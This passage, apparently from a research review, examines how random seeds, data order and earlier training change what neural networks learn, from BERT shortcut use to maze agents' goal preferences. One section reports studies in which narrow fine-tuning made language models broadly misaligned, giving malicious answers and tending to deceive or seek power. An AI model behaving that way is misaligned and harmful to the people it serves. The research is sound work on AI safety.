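where p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the share expected by luck. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. On two sets of science questions, agreement between copies peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If four options are equally popular, p_e is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means that two copies give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

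Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the copies began with the same wrong default answer and then settled on their own answers as they learned. The early peak therefore probably does not reflect shared knowledge.

A κ of 0.5 is also hard to interpret as evidence that the models differ in character, because models this small get many questions wrong, and κ cannot distinguish two models that follow different rules from two that guess differently. Other measurements varied less across seeds. Simple classifiers trained to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations gave similar results for different seeds. So the seed changed particular answers more than it changed what the models had learned about language.

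### How copies drift apart and come back together

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which allows a finer comparison than its top answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, made this comparison for five of the ten seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

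KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two copies give to token s in the same context, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the copies agree exactly. The researchers averaged it over the contexts of 4,662 tokens of held-out text and found four phases:

- **Up to about step 16:** every copy gives nearly equal probability to all tokens, as it did at the start.
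- **Steps 16 to 256:** the copies quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is, whatever the context.
- **Steps 256 to 2,000:** they diverge sharply as they begin to use context.
- **From step 2,000:** they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as different as they were at the start.

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the copies were all improving while growing less alike. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two contexts and two possible next words, and in each context one of the words is always correct. Both copies start by giving each word a 50% probability, so their average loss is 1 bit and the divergence between them is zero. Then one copy learns to give the correct word a 90% probability in the first context, and the other learns to do so in the second. Each copy's average loss falls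 to 0.58 bits, but the divergence between them rises to 0.63 bits. Once both have learned both contexts, the loss is 0.15 bits and the divergence is zero again. Copies that learn things in different orders therefore need not stay different if training continues until they have all learned the same things.

The copies became similar again on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but remained further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Competing goals also lead to different behavior only in unfamiliar situations, so rare tokens are probably a better guide to how the seed affects goals than the overall average is.

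Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The last two phases also appeared in repeated runs of BERT, although its saved checkpoints began too late to show the first two. The timing of the early phases is less certain because the learning rate was still rising then and may have influenced them.

Slow reconvergence is compatible with the steady κ of 0.5, because κ counts only each copy's top answer. The copies' probabilities can move closer together without changing either copy's top answer.

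### Fine-tuning: one hundred copies of BERT

The best-known case of a large seed effect in fine-tuning is in McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the output layer, then tested the copies on HANS, where shortcuts fail. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later sorted these same copies into basins.

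| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar kinds of example | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, pairs that share the same words | 5% | 55% |
| HANS, pairs with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |

The last row is a subset of the one above it. On MNLI, pairs of copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of examples. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526, so results on this familiar test gave almost no sign of how much the copies differed on HANS.

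Even the best copies were only modestly better than chance on the HANS pairs. Most copies relied on the shortcut to some extent, which suggests an inductive bias towards it, and the seed affected how strongly they relied on it. Performance on the other five of HANS's six main categories was fairly consistent across seeds.

BERT is a small model, but older experiments suggest that how much runs differ depends on a network's design as well as its size. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on artificial data that fit two rules equally well. Some kinds learned the same rule every time, but in others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and some the other.

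### When batch order splits the runs

The order of the data alone can divide runs into two groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. Some of the models had been pretrained with CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions. The researchers trained each setup with five seeds and reported that the only source of randomness was how the training images were divided into batches.

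One setup trained five copies of a transformer on random squiggles. Their median accuracy was 99.6% on new squiggles and above 95% on each of three unfamiliar kinds of object: handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs. But one copy did much worse than the others on all three. Another setup trained a convolutional network, an older design for images, on handwritten characters. Three copies scored above 80% on all the unfamiliar kinds of object, while two did much worse.

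These were the two setups that generalized best, and no other setup split on all three unfamiliar tests. When the researchers trained the CLIP transformer on colored, textured shapes instead, its median accuracy on squiggles was 50%, no better than guessing. Most copies seem to have used color and texture as an easier way to solve the task. Chance may matter most when a general rule and a narrower one are about equally easy to learn.

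With only five seeds, one failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, at 95% confidence.

### Why a lucky seed may be no better than the rest

A much larger experiment seems to contradict these results. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds. After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was about 0.15 points.

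Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves to see whether the best runs were really better. If some seeds produced better models, runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run was no better than average there.

The reason is that a run's errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both correctly. The observed share was 21.83%. A high-scoring run had therefore mostly been lucky on the particular test images.

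This makes it possible to separate luck from real differences. Let e_i be 1 if a run gets example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For a test with n examples, the variance of the error rate across runs is

(1/n²) [Σ_i Var(e_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(e_i, e_j)].

The first sum, which represents luck, has n terms, so after division by n² it shrinks as the test grows. The second has n(n − 1) terms, so it doesn't necessarily shrink. It is large if runs that get one example wrong also tend to get others wrong, as they would if they had learned a worse rule.

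On CIFAR-10, the first sum alone predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. This puts the standard deviation of the real differences at about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points. It was 0.52 points when training lasted four passes through the training data, so most of the early differences in quality had disappeared by the end.

This is compatible with the BERT results because Jordan compared two halves of a familiar test, while HANS focuses on cases that the familiar test barely covers. The covariance term is large on HANS because a model that relies on shared words will get nearly all the swapped sentences wrong. Luck in the choice of test sentences cannot explain the range from 0% to 66%, since independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points even on a test of 100 sentences.

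Suppose one in 1,000 familiar examples depends on the same rule as the swapped sentences. A copy that gets 66% of such examples right will score only 0.066 percentage points higher on the familiar test than a copy that gets none right. On a test made up entirely of such examples, the gap is 66 points. For the same reason, the two copies' training losses would be almost equal, so training does little to favor the copy that follows the rule.

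Jordan also found that runs differ more on unfamiliar sets of images. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the real differences in accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the usual validation images and 0.257 points, more than seven times as much, on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan found a similar increase on two other unfamiliar sets, but could not explain why.

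Accuracy also may not reveal a network's robustness, meaning its resistance to small changes in the input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits. They then used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that no change below a certain size would alter the network's answer. Across seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images with a proof had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points around an average of 54.3%.

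Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's test with two halves of 50 images. For the digit networks, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.96, so some seeds did produce more robust networks. For networks that detected frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Chance may explain much of the variation among the Mars networks, because at five of the six sizes of change tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to the 5 points that independent outcomes on 100 images could produce.

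However, the contrast between accuracy and robustness comes partly from the procedure. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it passed a fixed accuracy, which made the accuracies similar and may have given the networks different amounts of training.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds

Much of the concern about AI goals is about a model's general character, such as whether it deceives or tries to gain power, rather than how it handles one kind of sentence. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that very narrow training can change that character. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

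Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

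| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.66 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant effect with both seeds. The other three models in the table had one with a single seed, and the remaining seven had none. So whether the effect was significant was the same for both seeds in nine of the 12 models, mostly because neither run had a significant effect.

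The verdicts overstate the disagreement between seeds in the other three models. All ten differences in the table are in the same direction, and some nearly equal differences fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. For example, a difference of 1.00 counts as emergent misalignment in Qwen3-30B-Base, but one of 0.99 in Llama-3.1-70B does not. Conversely, DeepSeek-V3.1 is labeled "consistent" even though its two seeds are further apart than those of any other model. In these five models, the seed seems to have affected the strength of the change more than its direction.

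Misalignment in both of two seeds is weak evidence that a training setup consistently produces it, since a setup that does so in only 22% of runs could still give the same result.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. With one seed, Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of about 40. With the other, this held only up to step 12. Two runs heading in the same direction could therefore show different characters when compared at the same step.

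The content of the training data mattered more than the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. This is partly because the test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the medical data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) obtained a similar result with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned it with three seeds on each of several sets of incorrect advice, on subjects from health to car maintenance. Every set led to broad misalignment, to a similar degree, and the matching sets of correct advice did not. Changing the training schedule may not improve alignment much either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules and found no clearly better-aligned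 runs at a similar training loss.

Small changes to the data may matter more than any of these studies suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the training examples, and suggests that the effect may partly reflect quirks of the data and the evaluation rather than a stable change in the model. Repeating a run with a new seed cannot reveal this sensitivity, because every run uses the same examples.

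*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. It found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, much as models with similar accuracy can give different answers. It also found that the usual misalignment rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. Two runs that differ only in seed may therefore have the same overall score but differ in whether they tend to deceive or to seek power. Studies of seeds that report only the total would miss this difference.

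### Political preferences across seeds

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues measured how much a model's opinions vary with the random seed. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answered differently, and trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. A model's agreement score is the number of its answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either majority, so a score of 0.5 means the model favors neither side.

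The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards.

Every combination was run with three seeds, which controlled the order of the data, the initial values of the added LoRA weights and the answers sampled during GRPO. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, calculated as the root mean square over the 11 mixtures.

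| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

All these values are small compared with the effect of the data. In supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changing the data mixture moved the score from 0.00 to 0.99. The study's main finding also held for every seed. Training usually exaggerates an imbalance in the data, so a model trained on a modest majority of one side's answers favors that side by a larger margin than in the data. The training method affected this exaggeration more than the choice of model did, and the exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO.

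Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO generally makes a model less sensitive to the seed, and it did so in all three models when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning. When DPO followed GRPO, Qwen had its lowest sensitivity, but OLMo had the highest in the table. GRPO may add variation because the seed affects which answers the model tries, and therefore which rewards it learns from, but it did not increase sensitivity in Llama.

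In the longer procedures, the 11 final runs for each seed, one per mixture, all started from checkpoints trained on a balanced mixture with that seed. Any quirk of that earlier training could affect all 11 runs, so these comparisons effectively have closer to three independent observations per cell than 33.

The test also used survey questions that the models had seen in reworded form during training. Liu and colleagues did not report how much seeds differed on questions outside the training set, where Jordan's results suggest the spread would be larger. The agreement score is also an unreliable measure of political values. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the data mixture on the score usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers, so the three seeds could agree closely because they shared that preference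 rather than political values.

### Does the spread shrink with scale?

Larger models reconverged faster in experiments by Fehlauer and colleagues, which suggests that the seed might matter less as models grow. But the largest of those models had 410 million weights, and other measurements do not show this trend.

The only two outliers in PolyPythias were among the largest models. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would be in the largest group only 3.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence because nobody chose that group in advance. Jordan also fine-tuned 1,000 copies each of two sizes of BERT to recognize paraphrases. The real differences between copies had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger. The larger spread is probably due to unstable training, which other researchers have reduced by changing the learning rate,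 rather than to copies learning different rules.

The spread may also grow before it shrinks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. If a share p of runs succeeds and the groups' scores differ by d, the standard deviation across runs is about

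d√(p(1 − p)).

If every run either succeeds or fails, and the two outcomes' scores differ by d, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3d when 10% of runs succeed, 0.5d when half do, and 0.3d again when 90% do. A skill that becomes more common as models get larger will therefore vary most across seeds at intermediate sizes. Testing only very small and very large models could miss the range where the seed matters most.

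*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sudden jumps of this kind in the PolyPythias models, whose average accuracy was so stable. The jumps occurred when a model learned to attend to the tokens a task depends on. Averages over many tasks can hide these jumps, because different copies may succeed at different tasks.

The table shows how many seeds researchers have used at each scale in the studies above. It also includes a set of Llama-2 runs, mentioned by van der Wal and colleagues, whose checkpoints are not public.

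| Weights | Stage | Seeds per setup |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million to 410 million (PolyPythias) | Pretraining | 10 |
| 110 million and 340 million (BERT) | Fine-tuning | 100 to 1,000 |
| 7 billion (Llama-2) | Pretraining | 10 |
| 7 billion to 8 billion (Liu and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| 4 billion to 671 billion (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Fine-tuning | 2 |
| Undisclosed (GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 3 |

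None of these studies repeated pretraining in a model with more than 7 billion weights, and none used more than three seeds to fine-tune a model with 4 billion or more. For large models, the evidence can therefore show that an outcome is common, but it cannot rule out that a minority of seeds would produce a different character.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned on average, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. Consistent misalignment appeared only above 200 billion weights, but size alone did not ensure it. DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base have the same number of weights and differ mainly in that the base version has not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average effect was 3.74 points in the assistant and 1.82 in the base version, a difference larger than the gap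 between seeds in either model. With two seeds each, the comparison is only suggestive, but what the model had learned before fine-tuning seems to have mattered more than the seed.

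## How goals learned early shape goals learned later

Brown and Young varied the earlier training, which experiments on random seeds keep fixed. They used a maze game so simple that an agent's whole training history consists of one or two colored shapes.

### Mazes with colored shapes

In each episode, the agent starts at a random place in a new maze of 8 × 8 cells, about a fifth of them walls. The maze contains an object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earns 1 point and ends the episode, and each move that doesn't reach it subtracts 0.1 points. The agent receives a color image of the maze and can move in four directions. It is a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update changes the policy.

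The 12 goal objects combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. They trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

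Each test maze contained two objects. With one new color and two new shapes, there were 24 objects and 24 × 23/2 = 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either. Most of these choices had no counterpart in training, so the reward did not determine them.

The agents' choices in these tests were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that weren't near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of cases. One ranking of the 24 objects therefore mostly accounts for an agent's choices across all 276 pairs, which is good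 evidence that the agent has goals.

### What the second stage changed

Some features influenced the agents more than others. An agent trained only on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained only on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than color. The cross was the strongest feature and black, which was also the color of the walls, was the weakest.

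Agents trained in two stages often kept preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent that trained only on red crosses. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents.

This persistence may partly reflect the design of the experiment. The second stage in this example contained no blue diamonds, so the agent was never rewarded or penalized for how it responded to them. In Skriloff's experiments with alternating tasks, forgetting depended most on how often the two tasks required different answers to the same input. This explained about 50% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 22% for the learning rate and 13% for the time between switches. Early goals may therefore persist less when later training directly conflicts with them.

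When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and weakened its learning about the second goal's other feature. For example, an agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on red crosses. As a result, reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

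Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light. *PALMS* (2026) describes two explanations. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the light already predicts the food, so little prediction error remains to drive learning about the tone. In Mackintosh's account, the animal shifts its attention away from the tone because the tone is redundant. Brown and Young's model of their agents resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model.

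### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young call their model latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from its list of training goals by simulating the training of a much smaller system with only ten adjustable numbers:

1. **Describe the objects.** Each object has a list φ of ten entries, one for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else.
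2. **Calculate their values.** The ten adjustable numbers form a list w. Multiplying w by a fixed matrix S, the saliency matrix, gives a value for each feature. An object's value is the sum of its feature values, v = φ · Sw.
3. **Turn values into choices.** The probability of reaching object i is e^(v_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(v_j)), where the sum runs over the objects in the maze and the 1 stands for reaching none of them. This is a Boltzmann choice rule. For a single object, it reduces to σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).
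4. **Simulate training.** Change w by small steps that increase J = P + τh(P). P is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(P) is its entropy, which is highest when P is one half. The constant τ therefore limits how reliably the agent pursues its goal.
5. **Add the next stage.** Begin the second simulation with the values of w that the first one produced.

The saliency matrix S accounts for the experimental findings that agents learn about some features faster than others and that training on one feature can change the value of another. S has 55 adjustable entries. With τ and a common starting value for w, that makes 57 numbers, which the researchers fitted once for all 298 agents.

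If there is no distractor, the slope that training follows is

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ.

Only the factor Sᵀφ has a direction, and it stays the same throughout a stage, so w moves along a straight line. It stops when v = 1/τ, the target value. The result of a full stage is therefore

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

All the settings of w that give the goal its target value form a hyperplane, the ten-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. The formula projects w onto this hyperplane, which means it moves w to the nearest point on it. Training therefore makes the smallest change that gives the new goal its target value and leaves everything else as earlier training left it. With the fitted τ of 0.698, the target value is 1.43, at which an agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

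### The same two goals in either order

A simple example shows how the order of training can change a preference. Let S be the identity matrix, so the features don't affect one another, and let all values start at 0 with a target of 2.

Training on a red cross has to raise its value from 0 to 2 and divides the increase equally between the two features, so red and cross each rise to 1. A red ring is then already worth 1 because it is red. Training on it only needs to add 1 more, so red and ring each rise by 0.5.

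| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Each two-stage agent gives both training goals a value of at least 2, so by the model's standard it has fully learned both tasks. But in a maze with a red cross and a red ring, the agent that started with crosses chooses the cross in 62% of the episodes in which it reaches either object, compared with 38% for the agent that started with rings.

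The flip also occurs when Brown and Young's fitted values replace these simplified numbers in the same formula. Training on the cross first gives the cross a value of about 1.2 and the ring 0.4, while training on the ring first gives the cross 0.4 and the ring 0.9.

If the goals were a red cross and a blue ring, each stage in the simplified example would change different features, so the order would make no difference. Training on the red cross and red ring together, starting from zero, would give 4/3 to red and 2/3 each to cross and ring, with no preference between the two shapes.

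Repeating the two stages would also make the order matter less. The difference between the values of cross and ring halves with each stage, from 1 after the first to 0.125 after the fourth, though the shape that came first always stays ahead. This agrees with *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), which shows that training a linear model to convergence on one task after another amounts to repeated projection.

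Deep networks are less predictable. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a class of deep classifiers, provided training includes a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Each task still moves the network to a nearest solution, but the set of solutions is no longer flat or even convex. Repeating the tasks is therefore guaranteed to bring the network to a solution shared by all of them only if it starts close enough to one. Even a network with four weights trained on two tasks can forget severely. A few rounds of alternating training might therefore not remove the effects of task order from a real agent.

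### Do larger models also stay close to where they started?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar tendency in much larger networks. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did. The reward depended only on success or failure, and there was no explicit penalty for changing the model.

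The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because the model learns from its own outputs, so each update mostly changes the probabilities of answers it already gives. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own outputs. It reports that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting when the model generates fresh training examples at every epoch.

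These results support the idea that reinforcement learning finds a solution near its starting point. But the experiments measured distance between models' outputs, not between their weights or goals, and tested old skills. A model could keep its skills while its preferences changed. Supervised fine-tuning can also stay close to the original model if its examples are similar to that model's outputs. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels in the image experiment to minimize the distance, the fine-tuned model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

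### Why an early goal might block a later one

Latent policy gradients describe blocking without identifying what happens inside the network. Brown and Young suggest that gradient starvation and loss of plasticity could be involved.

Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one useful feature so well that too little error remains for it to learn another. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a small network that separates two groups of points. In one version, the network has to use both coordinates. In another, the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, and the network relies almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, although using both would leave a wider margin. Longer training and several standard remedies do not change this.

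The cause is the shape of the usual classification loss. If m measures how strongly the network favors the correct answer, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its gradient with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m). The gradient falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4, where it is about 28 times weaker. Once the network can classify an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to learning a second.

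The paper defines starvation precisely. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, meaning that strengthening i makes the network less responsive to j. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the data couple them in a certain way. The proof covers two-class classification with networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their weights. It doesn't cover PPO, but a similar argument applies. An agent that already goes to red objects will collect most red crosses, so learning to value crosses can increase its reward only slightly. Starvation could also help explain why the CoinRun agents ignored the coin once they had learned to run right.

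Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of two-category tasks in a row. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did little better than a linear model. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, its performance still collapsed after about 3 million steps, and most of the network's neurons eventually became dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active.

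Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same problem in conditions closer to Brown and Young's. Their PPO agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes, with 100 new mazes in each round. Agents that kept their weights between rounds did worse than agents that started each round with new random weights, even though every round's mazes came from the same distribution. Larger weights and more inactive neurons were correlated with poorer learning. The cause remains uncertain, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note counterexamples to many of the proposed explanations.

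Brown and Young's results fit gradient starvation better than a general loss of plasticity. Two-stage agents learned less about the second goal's new feature when the two goals shared their other feature than when they shared no features. Both groups had the same amount of earlier training, so a general loss of plasticity should have affected them about equally. The training curves also support gradient starvation. Rewards often dropped at the start of the second stage and then recovered quickly, but for some agents they hardly dropped at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

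Loss of plasticity may also take longer than two stages to appear. When Dohare and colleagues added image categories five at a time, earlier training helped the network until it had learned about 40 of them, and became a disadvantage only later. Both effects could contribute in longer training. Researchers could check for a general loss of plasticity by comparing how quickly experienced and untrained agents learn a goal that shares no features with the earlier goals.

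### Blocking compared with epistasis

Blocking resembles a common form of epistasis called diminishing returns. According to *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, biologists have found in yeast, bacteria and other organisms that a helpful mutation often helps less when the organism is already fitter. One explanation, described in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, is that as a trait approaches its best level, there is less left to gain. Similarly, an agent whose goal is already close to its target value has less left to gain.

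In the simplified model, suppose the value of cross rises by 1. If red is worth 0, this raises the probability of reaching a red cross from 50% to 73%. If red is already worth 1, the same change raises the probability from 73% to 88%. The benefit falls from 23 percentage points to 15 but remains positive, so this is magnitude epistasis, not sign epistasis.

Earlier, we saw that a fitness landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. That result assumes that no two genotypes are equally fit, so it doesn't apply here, and the two orders of training lead to different preferences. After training on a red ring, every setting in which red and ring add up to 2 is equally good. These settings form a level ridge instead of separate peaks, and training stops at the first point on the ridge that it reaches.

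History can therefore have lasting effects for two reasons. A population on a rugged fitness landscape can't reach another peak because it would have to pass through lower fitness on the way. An agent may instead be able to move to another solution without losing reward, but stay where it is because nothing in its training pushes it to move. Differences that last for this second reason should be much easier to remove. A few mazes in which the agent has to choose between a cross and a ring would be enough to make one solution earn more reward than another.

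The closest biological case is the *lacI* mutation that Karkare and colleagues studied in *E. coli*. Earlier changes often made the mutation harmful, which is a stronger form of blocking than in the simplified model.

### How much did the order explain?

Brown and Young compared latent policy gradients with two simpler versions to find out which parts of an agent's history matter. The memoryless version uses only the last training goal, and the simultaneous version uses all the goals but ignores their order. The table shows the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better, and how often each version correctly predicted the preferred object. For the last column, Brown and Young fitted each version to one-stage agents only and then tested it on two-stage agents.

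| Version | Loss, all agents | Correct preference | Loss, two-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| Simultaneous | 0.153 | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% | 0.185 |

Using all the goals an agent had trained on, instead of only the last, accounted for about 23% of the full model's improvement over random guessing, while using their order accounted for only 1%. Earlier training therefore substantially affected the agents' preferences, mostly through which goals they had trained on rather than the order.

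The 1% figure probably understates the importance of order in the cases where it matters. Agents trained in one stage have no training order, and among the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature. Most of the 276 test pairs also don't directly compare the features that changing the order would affect. Averaging over all agents and pairs can therefore hide large changes in a few preferences.

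Fitting the simultaneous version's 57 numbers may also have compensated for leaving out order. The last column of the table limits this possibility. The simultaneous version and the full model are identical when there is only one stage, so any difference between them on two-stage agents comes from how they combine the stages. In that column, including order reduced the loss by 8%. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture the effects of order, so a better model might show a larger effect.

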